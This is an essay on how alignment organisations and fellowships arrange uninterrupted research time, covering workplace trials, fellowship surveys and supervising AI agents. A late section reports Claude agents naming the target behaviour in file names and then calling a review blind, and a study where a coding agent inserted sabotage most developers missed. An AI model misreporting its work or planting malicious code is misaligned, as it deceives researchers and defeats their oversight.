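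Ferguson and Massimi interviewed 17 people at a software company whose leaders had, since June 2021, encouraged staff to cancel most meetings for one week a month. Some people used those weeks to concentrate, and others used them for impromptu collaboration that they didn't normally have time for. For a third group, little changed because the demands of their jobs stayed the same. People also found it harder to get their colleagues' attention without scheduled meetings. Someone who needs an answer may instead send several messages, possibly to a colleague who is trying to concentrate.

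After two years, the benefits still seemed mixed in the company's own surveys. A meeting-free week seems to give people more control over their time, but it doesn't protect them from interruptions unless colleagues also agree on when to leave each other alone.

### Reserving time in the calendar

Software can reserve time for focused work before colleagues fill the calendar with meetings. *Focused Time Saves Nine* (Das Swain, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomised trial with 89 workers who had never used such a tool. Those who received it said they performed better and were more immersed in their work. They also rearranged their activities and reduced their overall work activity. They may have achieved as much in less time, or they may have done less and felt better about it, and their own ratings of their performance can't show which.

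*Focus Time* (Saha and Iqbal, 2023) followed 25 workers for six weeks. Fifteen used a Microsoft tool that reserves up to four hours a day, shows them as busy and can silence their notifications. These fifteen reported less stress, anger and tiredness, and more excitement and satisfaction, than the ten who did not use it.

Saha and Iqbal asked 27 questions about wellbeing and engagement, so one or two significant differences would be likely by chance. They found more than that, but people who feel better in general tend to answer many such questions more positively, so the differences are not all independent evidence. Participants also knew whether they were using the tool, and all had been willing to try it. The study gives some reason to think that reserved time makes work more pleasant, at least for six weeks, but it didn't measure what people produced.

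A much larger trial did measure output. In late 2025, leaders of Microsoft's CoreAI organisation, which has thousands of developers, set out to give every developer at least 25 hours of focus time a week, including the fifth who had the least. Teams grouped their meetings together, required agendas and let people decline invitations. Some teams kept mornings for meetings and afternoons for thinking, the reverse of Perlow's arrangement. Senior leaders reviewed progress every two weeks.

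Houck and colleagues report that after eight weeks, developers in the programme had gained an average of 2.1 hours of focus time a week and were completing pull requests 13 per cent faster. The control group also improved, by half as much in focus time and about a quarter as much in pull-request speed, so the programme itself apparently added about one hour of focus time a week and ten percentage points of pull-request speed.

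The gain in output looks too large for focus time alone to explain. For a developer who already had 25 hours, one more hour is an increase of 4 per cent. Either that hour was unusually productive or something else helped, such as better meetings or the knowledge that senior leaders were watching. Developers can also complete more pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Houck and colleagues treat the number of pull requests as a measure of activity rather than of results.

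Houck and colleagues put more weight on a 25 per cent fall in "bad developer days", on which interruptions, faulty software builds and similar problems exceed a set threshold. That measure is partly circular, because too little focus time can itself make a day count as bad. They attribute about half of the improvement to focus time and think the rest came from developers using their extra capacity to fix long-standing problems in their code. This is plausible, but they don't explain how they chose the control group. Eight weeks is also too short to show whether the improvement will last, and Perlow's experience suggests that it may fade once leaders stop paying attention.

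Microsoft researchers helped run all three studies, and two of the studies tested Microsoft's own product. The results may still be correct, but a trial by researchers with no commercial interest in the outcome would be more convincing.

### Notifications, email and a red light

People can also protect a block of time by silencing their phones. In *Student programming behavior with and without phone notification suppression*, Eddington, Poulsen and colleagues (2026) tested this with 22 students on a programming course in autumn 2025. The students' programming software reminded them to use an app that blocked notifications during about half of eight assignments, chosen partly at random for each student. The researchers recorded every keystroke and counted a pause of at least five minutes as a break.

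Students took 19 per cent fewer breaks while notifications were off (95 per cent confidence interval about 6 to 30 per cent), but their breaks were no shorter. Fourteen students took fewer breaks and eight took as many or more. Eddington and colleagues suggest that blocking notifications helps many people but makes things slightly worse for others, perhaps because they worry about missing something. However, each student did only about four assignments in each condition, so some could have appeared to do worse by chance.

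The comparison was also less random than it sounds. Twenty-two students each doing eight assignments would give 176 observations, but the analysis had 201, so some assignments must have counted partly as blocked and partly as unblocked. A phone counted as blocked while the app was on screen or the phone was locked, so a student who picked it up to read something would have switched to the unblocked condition just as they stopped typing. This could make blocking notifications look more effective than it was.

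Counting pauses would be misleading for conceptual research, because someone who stops typing for ten minutes to work out why a definition fails may be doing their best work of the day. Eddington and colleagues did not measure the quality of the programs or how long the benefit lasted after the course.

They mention one study that came closer to measuring quality, in which do-not-disturb strategies reduced errors in clinical paperwork. This is evidence that protection from interruptions can prevent mistakes, but preventing mistakes is different from having new ideas. In another study they describe, people who went without notifications for 24 hours felt both more productive and more anxious.

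Saha and Iqbal cite research by Kushlev and Dunn in which limiting how often people checked email reduced their stress. Ferguson and Massimi cite another study in which workers who checked email at set intervals were more productive, but people with orderly habits may be more productive for other reasons. Checking email two or three times a day is still a sensible default for researchers who don't handle emergencies, because it is easy to try and to reverse.

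A visible signal can discourage in-person interruptions. FlowLight is a small lamp that turns red when its owner has been using the keyboard and mouse much more than usual, yellow when the owner is away, and green otherwise. Researchers installed it for 449 employees of a multinational company in 12 countries. Among 36 people who kept adequate records, interruptions fell from 4.1 to 2.2 a day. In a survey, 59 per cent of users said they felt more productive and 20 per cent disagreed. Two months after installation, 86 per cent were still using the software.

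The colour of the lamp probably explains only a small part of that fall. In a sample of users, the lamp was red about 14 per cent of the time. If interruptions were spread evenly over the day and red lamps stopped all of them, the number would fall by about 14 per cent, not by nearly half. The lamps may also have reminded people that interruptions are disruptive, even when the light was green. Perlow's engineers described a similar change in how they treated one another. But the study had no comparison group without lamps, and people logged their own interruptions, so they may also have recorded fewer as the novelty wore off.

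FlowLight is a poor fit for conceptual work because it treats an idle keyboard as a sign that someone is available. One user objected that they were busiest when thinking or writing on paper. About a quarter of the people interviewed noticed that colleagues took a green light as an invitation to visit. A researcher who wants to think would do better to set the colour by hand or close the door.

### Fewer walls, less conversation

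Removing office walls can make people talk to each other less, though companies often do it hoping for the opposite. In *The impact of the 'open' workspace on human collaboration*, Bernstein and Turban (2018) studied two large companies that moved staff from cubicles to open rooms. Fifty-two employees at one company and 100 at the other wore badges that detected when they were facing and talking to each other. Face-to-face interaction fell by about 70 per cent at both companies, and people sent more email. Interaction was still lower more than two months after the moves.

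At the first company, face-to-face interaction dropped by about four hours per person per day, while each person sent roughly four more emails and seven more instant messages to other participants. So few extra messages could hardly have replaced four hours of conversation. People seem to have withdrawn from one another, although neither company kept cubicles on a comparable floor as a control.

The badges couldn't measure concentration, and less conversation doesn't necessarily mean more of it. The only evidence on performance comes from executives at one company, who told the researchers that productivity had declined by the company's own measures. An organisation that wants both quiet mornings and useful conversation at lunch has little reason to expect an open room to provide either. Private rooms for thinking and a shared space for talking are probably a safer choice, if the organisation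 can afford them.

### Long grants for scientists

All of these policies change people's working hours, but several advocates of protected time in alignment research want it to last for years. The best-known evidence on longer periods comes from biomedical research. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (*Incentives and Creativity*, 2009) compared scientists supported by two American funders. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds selected investigators for long periods, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health, a government agency, reviews its grants more often, expects applicants to deliver results they defined in advance, and is less forgiving of failure.

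Howard Hughes investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists with government grants. Their research also changed direction in ways that suggest they were exploring new subjects. These outcomes reflect the quality of ideas more directly than anything measured in the workplace trials, although other scientists may cite a paper partly because its author holds a prestigious award.

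The institute chooses people it expects to succeed, so a simple comparison would be unfair. Azoulay and colleagues used two methods to reduce this problem. They gave more weight to government-funded scientists whose records resembled those of the Howard Hughes investigators, and they compared changes over time rather than final results:

effect = (investigators after − investigators before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

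Suppose both groups start with one high-impact paper a year. If the investigators rise to 1.8 and the comparison scientists to 1.3, the estimated effect is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 papers a year. Subtracting the comparison group's gain removes any improvement both groups would have made anyway.

Matching scientists on their records doesn't help if the selectors can see something the records don't show. Suppose 100 scientists have identical publications and 20 of them are about to make a major discovery. A committee reads their plans and chooses 20 people, including ten of those about to succeed. Then 50 per cent of the winners make a major discovery, compared with 12.5 per cent of the other 80. The winners' success rate is four times as high even though the award had no effect on anyone. Real committees may be worse at spotting such people, but a good committee is supposed to be able to.

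The research blog Nintil calls the reported effect huge and "perhaps too good to be true". It also says the model would probably work less well on a larger scale, because the institute funds a narrow elite. According to the blog, Azoulay is also unsure whether the model would scale. The same doubt applies to Benson-Tilsen's proposal to pay newcomers for up to four years of original work. Established scientists who do well with freedom have already shown they can choose good problems, which most newcomers have not. The study is better evidence for giving proven alignment researchers longer grants.

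Long-term funding also doesn't guarantee quiet hours, and researchers can have them without it. A biologist with a secure grant may spend every day in meetings with a large laboratory. The award changed several things at once, including the length of funding, the freedom to change plans and the consequences of failure. If it did cause the improvement, any of these could be responsible, and none of them requires long stretches of solitary thought.

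Longer grants may still free some time indirectly. If an application takes six weeks to write and one in four succeeds, a researcher spends an average of 24 weeks writing applications for each grant won. That is 15 per cent of a three-year grant but 8 per cent of a six-year one, so the longer grant saves about four weeks a year. Those weeks become useful thinking time only if other work doesn't fill them.

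Sabbaticals, relief from teaching and posts at research institutes free time more directly, but they raise the same problem of selection. A professor may apply for a sabbatical because a promising project is ready to finish, so a good year afterwards would be weak evidence that the free time helped. A more informative study would compare people whose turn came at a fixed point in a rota, or choose by lottery among equally qualified applicants. It would also have to record how people spent the time, because a professor who stops teaching may take on more committee work and gain no time to think.

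## How alignment programmes and laboratories arrange the working day

Most of the workplace trials involved programmers, and the study of long grants involved biologists. Programmes that train alignment researchers provide evidence from people in the field, but it is weaker because the programmes have mainly surveyed their own participants instead of comparing two schedules.

MATS pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. MATS (2026) announced a summer 2026 format in which fellows work on a research project for 12 weeks and share an office, meals and housing. Pivotal runs a shorter fellowship of the same kind in London. AFFINE held a retreat on alignment theory in a chateau at Hostačov, in the Czech countryside, from 28 April to 28 May. *Thinkhaven* proposes a month of practice in thinking original thoughts.

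| Programme | Length | Regular commitments | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks, then 6 to 12 months for most fellows | Weekly meetings with a mentor and a research manager | A research plan and a poster |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks, then up to 6 months for strong projects | Weekly meetings with a mentor and a research manager | A research project |
| AFFINE | One month | Talks and workshops on four days a week | None |
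| Thinkhaven (proposed) | One month | Meetings with mentors and coaches | 500 words a day and a 2,500-word essay every fortnight |

The organisers describe meetings and deliverables in much more detail than any hours when nobody may contact a participant. Whether participants get long blocks of uninterrupted time therefore depends mostly on what happens between the scheduled events.

### Which meetings scholars wanted

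In the winter of 2023–24, 63 scholars took part in MATS, most of them in Berkeley. MATS held fewer seminars than before, 12 with guest speakers, and made them optional. It also introduced seven weekly discussions of AI strategy, which scholars attended unless they opted out. About 57 per cent of scholars would have preferred fewer discussions, including 6 per cent who wanted many fewer, and the median scholar went to four. MATS then decided that scholars in later programmes would have to opt in to the discussions.

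Each discussion lasted an hour or an hour and a half, but one scholar said it took about half a day with the reading, and that this time became harder to spare as deadlines approached. At that rate, four discussions take two working days. Some scholars also found the material too basic or wanted better facilitators. The survey shows that many preferred to spend the time on something else, though not necessarily on thinking alone.

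Scholars were happier with their research managers, who checked in with them about progress and obstacles. The median scholar estimated that these meetings increased what they accomplished by 10 per cent and gave them ten more productive hours over ten weeks. MATS considers the questions behind these two estimates functionally similar, but the estimates match only if scholars had about 100 productive hours over the ten weeks, or two per working day. If every hour of a 40-hour week was productive, ten extra hours would be a gain of 2.5 per cent. The meetings may have mostly helped scholars choose better tasks, or the scholars may have been guessing.

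The ten hours may also not subtract the time spent in the meetings. If the meetings took half an hour a week, the net gain would be about five hours. They would still be a better use of time than the strategy discussions, probably because they dealt with whatever was holding up each scholar. One experienced researcher who worked alone saw little need for a manager to stay on track, so established conceptual researchers may benefit less than newcomers.

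The venue mattered too. The programme took place at Lighthaven, a renovated inn with six buildings where many scholars lived and worked. One mentor got less done there than at Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, and thought this was mostly because people interrupted more often in Lighthaven's public areas. Another had to meet scholars on a couch in a public area. MATS replied that it would have found private space for them if they had raised the problem during the programme. People may put up with interruptions for weeks without mentioning them, so an organisation that offers quiet rooms only on request could easily underestimate the demand.

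Bernstein and Turban found that office workers talked to each other less after moving to an open-plan office, so open spaces don't always bring more interruptions. They may still bring more at a place like Lighthaven, where people come partly to meet each other.

### A week at MATS in 2026

According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows commit 40 hours a week to research, meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages in between. MATS also expects them to attend most organised events. *What I like about MATS and Research Management*, a research manager's account, gives 30 minutes as the default length of the weekly mentor meeting. The research manager helps with nearly everything else, including career plans and sleep.

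These commitments leave most of the week free, but their timing matters as much as their total length. Suppose a fellow has eight one-hour events in a five-day, 40-hour week. If all eight fall on one day, the other four days remain clear. If each falls on a different morning or afternoon, only two half-days remain clear, although the fellow still has 32 hours for research.

Kane (2026), in *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, describes a week organised around one meeting. Every Thursday morning, Kane's team presented its results to two mentors, Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic. The feedback was valuable, though it sometimes revealed that Kane had spent a full day on something that could never have worked. Outside the meeting, the mentors were mostly unavailable and only occasionally had time for questions on Slack, so Kane advises fellows to reply quickly when a mentor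 writes.

This arrangement protects the mentor's concentration better than the fellow's, because the mentor can choose when to answer while the fellow has to watch for messages. It may still be worthwhile, since a one-minute reply on Tuesday could save the fellow from working on a doomed experiment until Thursday.

Kane also learned a lot from unplanned conversation. Two of Kane's ideas were good, but other people were already pursuing them, and Kane found this out only by chatting with other fellows at dinner. More time alone would not have helped, because other people had the relevant information.

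Some fellows get more time by working longer days. Kane usually worked from about 9 a.m. until 11 p.m. or midnight, with breaks, and at first believed that most fellows worked 10 to 12 hours a day. When Kane later asked other fellows, most disagreed. The typical week is therefore probably closer to MATS's stated commitment of 40 hours than to Kane's schedule, though neither is a measurement of fellows' hours.

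Twelve weeks is short for a problem that takes months to understand. Kane's team spent about five of them exploring before it chose a project, and Kane believes that most teams took two weeks or less. MATS reports that about three quarters of fellows continue into an extension of another 6 to 12 months, and expects them to work with high autonomy. If three quarters of fellows stay for six more months, the extension adds an average of 4.5 months per fellow to the initial 2.8, and accounts for 62 per cent of all the time fellows spend at MATS. If they stay for twelve, it accounts for 76 per cent.

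Fellows have to earn this freedom. MATS awards extensions based on a mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the work from the first 12 weeks. MATS says more than 80 per cent of applicants succeed, but a fellow who spends the 12 weeks discovering that a problem is harder than it looked has less to show than one who picked something easier. Wentworth's story of Alice and Bob describes the same pressure to choose easier problems.

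### AFFINE's struggle against visible results

AFFINE's organisers brought together 30 participants to study the whole alignment problem without pressure to produce new research. They planned about eight hours a day from Monday to Friday, with free weekends and time for both solitary work and collaboration. The actual timetable was fuller, with talks and workshops on four days a week and participant-led activities on two. If those days did not overlap, only one day a week had nothing scheduled.

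The organisers told participants that nobody would judge them on their output. According to AFFINE, the participants didn't believe this and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. One participant recalls that halfway through the month the organisers called a compulsory session and told everyone to stop, because they were focusing far too much on visible results. The organisers think that stating the goal plainly is what finally worked. They wanted ambitious theoretical work, nothing empirical, and nothing on which anyone could make much progress in a month.

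The organisers blame the participants' disbelief on the outside world, where people are judged by their output. But the organisers' own plans may have contributed. Before the seminar, they announced that about ten participants would go on to a year-long fellowship if funding allowed, and that collaborative ability would count in the selection. Anyone who hoped for a place had good reason to try to impress them.

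An employer could easily have the same trouble with protected mornings. If promotion depends on papers, researchers will probably use the mornings to write papers, whatever the official purpose. Hiding each morning's results from managers would not change this, because the papers would still count toward promotion at the end of the year.

In a comment on AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), Johannes Mayer, who later became an AFFINE mentor, predicted that studying would become an escape from the hard problem. Mayer had tried to teach alignment research and found that people would rather learn linear algebra, which may be difficult but at least has a clear path. Mateusz Bagiński, who created AFFINE, replied that people first need to learn which approaches fail and why. Both could be right, since the same textbook can prepare one person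 for the problem and help another avoid it. The two look the same on a timetable, but a mentor might be able to tell them apart by asking what the reading is for.

On a ten-point scale, participants gave the seminar average ratings of 9.1 for how strongly they would recommend it, 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem, 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity and 8.1 for its long-term effect on their mental state. The organisers published these figures a month after the seminar, so the ratings of long-term effects were largely forecasts.

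Such ratings are also nearly useless for choosing between schedules, because people who choose a theory retreat and people who choose a research fellowship evidently both tend to like what they chose. MATS scholars, who had weekly meetings, milestones and deadlines, rated their likelihood of recommending the programme at 9.2 in the winter of 2023–24. A more recent group of fellows gave 9.4.

### Protection from deadlines, but not from people

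AFFINE's organisers consider thinking as a group around a whiteboard the most valuable thing participants did. They plan to schedule less at the next seminar, due in January 2027, to leave more room for it. Participants' comments suggest that they valued freedom from deadlines. One told AFFINE that similar events usually last a day or a weekend, which forces people to sprint, whereas this one left time to wander through interesting ideas.

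The organisers' description of an imaginary but typical day shows how little protection participants had from interruption by one another. Someone plans to spend the evening reading papers, walks past a whiteboard, and ends up in an argument about how minds fit into their environment. The organisers describe this fondly, and the argument may well have been worth more than the papers. But a person who needed a quiet evening to work through a proof would have had to avoid the other participants.

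The experiments on routes and on brainstorming give some reason to doubt that constant conversation is best. However, AFFINE's participants were mostly trying to understand existing ideas, and someone stuck on a definition can get more from a five-minute explanation than from an hour alone. Solitude is probably more useful once people understand the problem and are looking for a new approach.

AFFINE participants used a custom app to list topics they were willing to explain, and others could arrange a session with them. This could reduce interruptions without reducing conversation, because people can schedule their questions instead of interrupting someone to ask them. Perlow's engineers similarly learned to ask for help before their quiet mornings began.

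The organisers admit that they can't measure whether participants thought more freely, and instead cite the number of whiteboards participants filled and refilled. That is some evidence of lively discussion, but full whiteboards are also a visible result.

### Writing every day

Thinkhaven would take almost the opposite approach, requiring output every day. Participants would write at least 500 words a day in a research journal. Each entry should contain at least one new question, but would not need a conclusion. The daily word count is the same as at Inkhaven, a residency at Lighthaven in November 2025 whose participants had to publish at least 500 words a day or leave. Thinkhaven participants would also write a 2,500-word essay every fortnight, for a total of at least 19,000 words in four weeks.

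The daily question is meant to stop people from going in circles. For example, someone might start with the complaint that alignment research has poor feedback, then ask what good feedback would look like and which other fields made progress without it. These questions are easier to investigate than the complaint, and a mentor can see whether the person is making progress.

There is little evidence on whether this works. The proposer tried it for a week and found that too short for the long essay, so the proposal allows two weeks. The journal worked better as a way to start the morning than as something to finish before midnight. A friend who tried the format at first found the journal a chore, but changing the prompts made it more useful.

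The proposer's main inspiration was a period in 2022 when staff at Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind Inkhaven, aimed to write a blog post's worth of material each day. They read one another's work every morning. The proposer, who took part, found that the routine helped people keep having new thoughts and express them clearly. None of these trials had a comparison group, and people who run a writing residency may enjoy daily writing more than most researchers do.

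One commenter on the proposal, who often spends up to a month on a single essay, expected forced daily writing to be poor. The proposer replied that some poor writing alongside good thinking is fine. The disagreement is partly about whether writing is part of thinking or a report on it. If 500 words take an hour, someone who thinks first and writes afterwards loses a third of a three-hour morning to the journal, while someone who thinks by writing loses almost no thinking time.

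Some ideas also develop too slowly for a fortnightly deadline. In *2025 Inkhaven Writing Interview*, Gwern traces an essay about the importance of computing power in AI back to reading from around 2011. The argument came together only in 2020, when the paper on the language model GPT-3 appeared. A journal could have recorded the observations along the way, but no deadline in 2015 would have produced the essay. However, Gwern was recalling an idea that succeeded, and people can also keep notes for nine years without reaching an argument.

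Thinkhaven's proposer thinks it essential that writers expect somebody to read their journals, but suggests an out-of-the-way blog so that they feel free to have stupid ideas. The students Diehl and Stroebe studied had far fewer ideas when they believed others would watch or judge them. An obscure blog may be a reasonable compromise, because the reader is distant and the writer chooses what to show.

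### Mentors and laboratory staff

These programmes give newcomers time partly by taking it from others. Gwern coached writers at Inkhaven and held office hours of one or two hours roughly every other day, which averages about 45 minutes a day. The residency still cut into Gwern's own writing time more than expected. Gwern also spent time chatting with participants, so the office hours were not the only cause, but this fits Graham's argument that a meeting takes up more working time than the meeting itself lasts.

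MATS mentors face the same trade-off. In the winter of 2023–24, 95 per cent said that an additional scholar would have taken time from their own projects. Research managers helped a little, saving the median mentor four hours over the programme. Asking conceptual researchers to mentor could slow the field if Soares is right that progress depends mostly on people already far along in their own line of research, but it could speed the field up if newcomers mainly carry out experiments that a mentor has no time for.

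It is less clear how researchers at the host offices and AI companies spend an ordinary day. FAR Labs, a Berkeley office that has hosted some MATS scholars during their extensions, runs a weekly seminar series, and one mentor's remark suggests that Constellation is a good place to concentrate. Neither the seminars nor the remark shows whether people at these offices have agreed on hours without interruptions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team takes two weeks to try to find out whether a direction is promising, which limits how long researchers pursue an idea but not how often anyone interrupts them.

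In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) studied how AI was changing its employees' work by surveying 132 of its engineers and researchers, conducting 53 interviews and analysing how staff used Claude Code, its programming agent. It concluded that AI was radically changing software developers' work, and that this caused both hope and concern. Fast Company Middle East's *Anthropic’s office is surprisingly AI-first, even for an AI company* reports that employees now rely on Claude models for most of their daily work, and that tasks that once required several programs and coordination between teams now begin with a single prompt.

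Some of those prompts probably replace questions to colleagues, who can then concentrate for longer. But the researcher may miss information that a colleague would have mentioned and that isn't available to the model, such as that another team has already tried the idea.

Free hours may also do little for someone who feels unable to use them playfully. Kane noticed that many people at MATS, especially mentors from Anthropic, worked so urgently that they lost interest in most other things. A reader replied that such people might struggle to judge whether they were working on the right problem. Benson-Tilsen similarly worries that urgency makes people reject new ideas too quickly.

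### Agents that need answers

AI agents are models that carry out a task in many steps, such as writing a program, running it and correcting the errors. A researcher who hands an experiment to an agent is free to think until the agent finishes or needs help. A three-hour wait gives the researcher a long block for thinking, but five minutes is too short to begin anything difficult, and many people start another agent instead.

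Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 researchers and developers at Microsoft who regularly ran several agents at once for *ParallelPilot*. The participants spent 45 per cent of their coding time supervising several agents, 49 per cent working with one, and 6 per cent coding without AI. Eight of the 14 usually ran three sessions. They typically started extra sessions because they were waiting for something, such as an agent or a test.

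In a study by Long and colleagues, running several agents at once kept participants busy but left them little time to think. One participant who ran five or six agents described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or redirecting it. Others failed to notice that an agent had stopped and needed an answer, forgot which session was working on what, or struggled to resume their work after an interruption. Long and colleagues recruited people with extensive experience of parallel agents, so most researchers probably have a milder version of the problem.

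Better software can help with some of this. Long and colleagues built a tool for planning tasks across agents, recording what each agent did and showing which needed attention. In an experiment, 16 people tried matched sets of short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63 per cent higher rate, supervised about one more agent at their busiest, and reported switching contexts less. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

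For alignment research, that last result may matter more than the gain in speed. A programmer can often test whether a feature works, but a researcher who misunderstands an experiment may publish a false conclusion. Researchers can hardly read everything their agents write. Long and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic of about 3,200 words of output for a single task, which takes over 13 minutes to read at a normal speed of 238 words a minute. Three agents that each finish such a task every 15 minutes would produce about 40 minutes of reading in that time.

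People also miss serious problems when they are supposed to be checking. Long and colleagues describe a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 per cent failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor warned them explicitly, 56 per cent accepted the malicious code. Most had reviewed the code very little, so more time might have helped, but only if they had spent it reading the code.

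Kane could manage two Claude agents working on separate experiments, along with one or two more for small jobs such as drawing graphs. When Kane tried four full experiments at once, all four had critical logical flaws, because Kane could no longer keep them all in mind. This is only a rough guide to how many agents one researcher can manage, because it reflects one person's experience with the models of early 2026. Newer models may need less supervision.

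Some of the mistakes were hard to see. Kane often asked Claude to have another copy of the model look at some data and guess, without being told, what behaviour the data showed. Claude frequently named the behaviour in the file name and then reported that the review had been blind. A researcher would miss this by reading only the summary and would probably catch it by reading the files, but reading the files takes the same concentration that running several agents uses up.

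Researchers can put off answering an agent's question without causing offence, unlike a colleague's. If they silence the notifications, they lose only the agent's time. Researchers who stop work to supervise agents are therefore partly interrupting themselves, as they do when they check email, and a rule about when colleagues may knock will not prevent this.

### Faster work and more valuable work

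People who run several agents may feel productive without getting more of value done. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, between February and April. The median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded.

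METR suggests that people take on less important tasks that AI has made quick. For instance, a researcher might have an agent build an interactive display of some results. Building it by hand would have taken days, so the gain in speed looks impressive, but the project may hardly need it. An agent started to fill a five-minute wait seems especially likely to get such a task, because working out what would be more valuable takes longer than five minutes.

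Even the lower estimates may be too high. In an early 2025 study, METR found that people overestimated the time AI saved them on tasks by an average of 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the new survey. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. The published results cover speed and value but not attention, so they can't show whether interruptions from agents explain the gap between gains in speed and gains in value.

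### Whether longer runs will free longer blocks

Researchers might regain their mornings for solitary thinking if agents could work longer without help. METR reported in November 2026 that public models could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The figure was about one hour in March 2025 and is now doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

These figures measure how long the task would take a person, not how long the agent runs. If an agent works ten times as fast as a person, it finishes a 27-hour task in 2.7 hours, which would leave most of a morning free. But the researcher then has to check whether this run was one of the half that failed. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the task by hand, it takes another 2.7 hours and fills the afternoon.

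The number of agents matters as much as how long each one runs. Suppose each of n agents needs attention at random moments, on average once every r hours. The formula used earlier for interruptions from colleagues then gives the chance that a block of t hours passes without a request:

P(no request) = e^(−nt/r)

If a researcher runs one agent that needs help every two hours on average, a 90-minute block has a 47 per cent chance of passing undisturbed. With three such agents, the chance is 11 per cent. If better models need help only every six hours, the chance with three agents rises to 47 per cent, but it falls back to 11 per cent if the researcher responds by running nine.

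Longer runs do make it cheaper to ignore an agent. Suppose a researcher starts an agent at nine and doesn't look at it until noon. If the agent gets stuck, it waits. On average, it works for r(1 − e^(−3/r)) of the three hours:

| Average time before the agent needs help | Average time it works in three unattended hours |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes (17%) |
| 2 hours | 1 hour 33 minutes (52%) |
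| 6 hours | 2 hours 22 minutes (79%) |
| 24 hours | 2 hours 49 minutes (94%) |

An empirical researcher whose agents get stuck every half hour loses most of their output by taking a quiet morning. Once the agents can work for six hours without help, the researcher loses only about a fifth of it. This is the best reason to expect protected time to become easier, though it assumes that an agent stops when it hits a problem. An agent that continues a flawed experiment for three hours also wastes the time of whoever has to find the flaw.

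Researchers can also choose how long their experiments run. Kane at first left experiments running from midnight until about eight, then realised that 32 processors could do in 30 minutes what two did in eight hours, using the same 16 processor-hours. Shorter runs give much faster feedback, which Nanda recommends. But a researcher who does them one after another all day has a result to deal with every half hour, whereas a long experiment started at nine leaves nothing to check until the evening.

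Which is better depends on whether the researcher lacks results or ideas about what they mean. Conceptual researchers have fewer experiments to run, so they can probably already ignore their agents for a morning. Empirical researchers will have to decide whether to use the time saved by better agents to think or to run more agents. So far, many seem to choose more agents. One of Long and colleagues' participants said they ran several sessions at once to keep both the agents and themselves busy.

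## A schedule for alignment organisations and a way to test it

An organisation can try protected mornings before anyone has proved that they help, since they require few resources and are easy to drop. But it should know which parts of the policy are supported by experiments. In the table, "experiment" means that experiments support the advice, usually on tasks lasting minutes. "Mechanism" means that the advice follows from a plausible account of how people work, but no good experiment has tested it directly. "Preference" means that the organisation might as well ask its staff what they prefer.

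| Part of the policy | Grade | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody interrupts people during hard work | Experiment | The hardest task was a student essay |
| Everyone keeps the same quiet hours | Mechanism | The main trial had 17 people and no control group |
| Quiet hours fall in the morning | Preference | No trial has compared mornings with afternoons |
| Organisers group meetings together | Mechanism | Microsoft's programme changed several things at once |
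| Seminars and discussions are optional | Preference | The evidence is a survey of one programme |
| Urgent requests go through one channel | Mechanism | The advice comes from engineers' experience |
| People who are stuck take a break | Experiment | The benefit is small for insight problems |
| They choose when to take it | Mechanism | Two studies disagree |
| People think separately before comparing ideas | Experiment | Most studies counted ideas and did not check answers |
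| A colleague criticises the work every week | Mechanism | Intermittent contact lost its advantage when people could reload their best answer |
| Researchers check AI agents at set times | Mechanism | No trial has measured the quality of the research |

The proposal for quiet hours gets three different grades because it combines several claims. Interruptions seem to make essays worse, but it doesn't follow that a whole office should be quiet at the same time, or that it should be quiet before lunch.

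### Rules for the whole organisation

Everyone keeps quiet hours from 9 to 12 on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday, for a total of nine hours a week. Perlow's engineers liked this arrangement best. During those hours nobody visits, calls or expects a reply. Most meetings take place on Wednesday, and people opt in to seminars.

Under this schedule, one person on a rota takes urgent requests and decides whether to disturb anybody else. Google's *Dealing with Interrupts*, a chapter of advice for the engineers who keep its services running, recommends this arrangement. It says people should know when they arrive whether they will work on projects or handle interruptions. Each assignment should ideally last a week, and at least half a day. Google estimates that a person loses a couple of productive hours to a 20-minute interruption, but gives no data for this.

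Researchers who get stuck write down the next step and any half-formed doubt, then leave the desk. Once a week, a colleague reads a page of each researcher's work and writes down objections before the two talk, so that the colleague's view stays independent.

### Two sample weeks

A conceptual researcher might have this week:

| Day | 9.00 to 12.00 | 1.00 to 5.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Protected block, starting from a blank page | Protected block until 4.00, then messages |
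| Tuesday | Protected block | Reading, messages and colleagues' questions |
| Wednesday | Meetings | An hour of criticism from a colleague, then an optional seminar |
| Thursday | Protected block, starting with the colleague's objections | Protected block until 4.00, then messages |
| Friday | Protected block that the researcher keeps by choice | A one-page note for the colleague, then administration |

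An empirical team of four might have this one:

| Day | 9.00 to 12.00 | 1.00 to 5.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Quiet work on recent results, with one check on agents at 10.30 | Planning meeting, then experiments |
| Tuesday | Quiet work, with one check on agents at 10.30 | Experiments, work in pairs and questions |
| Wednesday | Meetings | Optional seminar, then experiments |
| Thursday | Quiet work, with one check on agents at 10.30 | Each member tries to break another's result by reading the raw outputs |
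| Friday | The team rereads Thursday's examples and agrees what they mean | New experiments, including long runs for the weekend |

The conceptual researcher has 18 protected hours and each member of the empirical team has nine. No experiment supports that ratio. The conceptual researcher gets more time because they probably have more to reconstruct after an interruption and receive fewer new results in a day. Because an empirical team learns something from each experiment, long periods without discussion delay its next decision. The team waits until Friday to interpret Thursday's examples so that everyone can sleep on them first.

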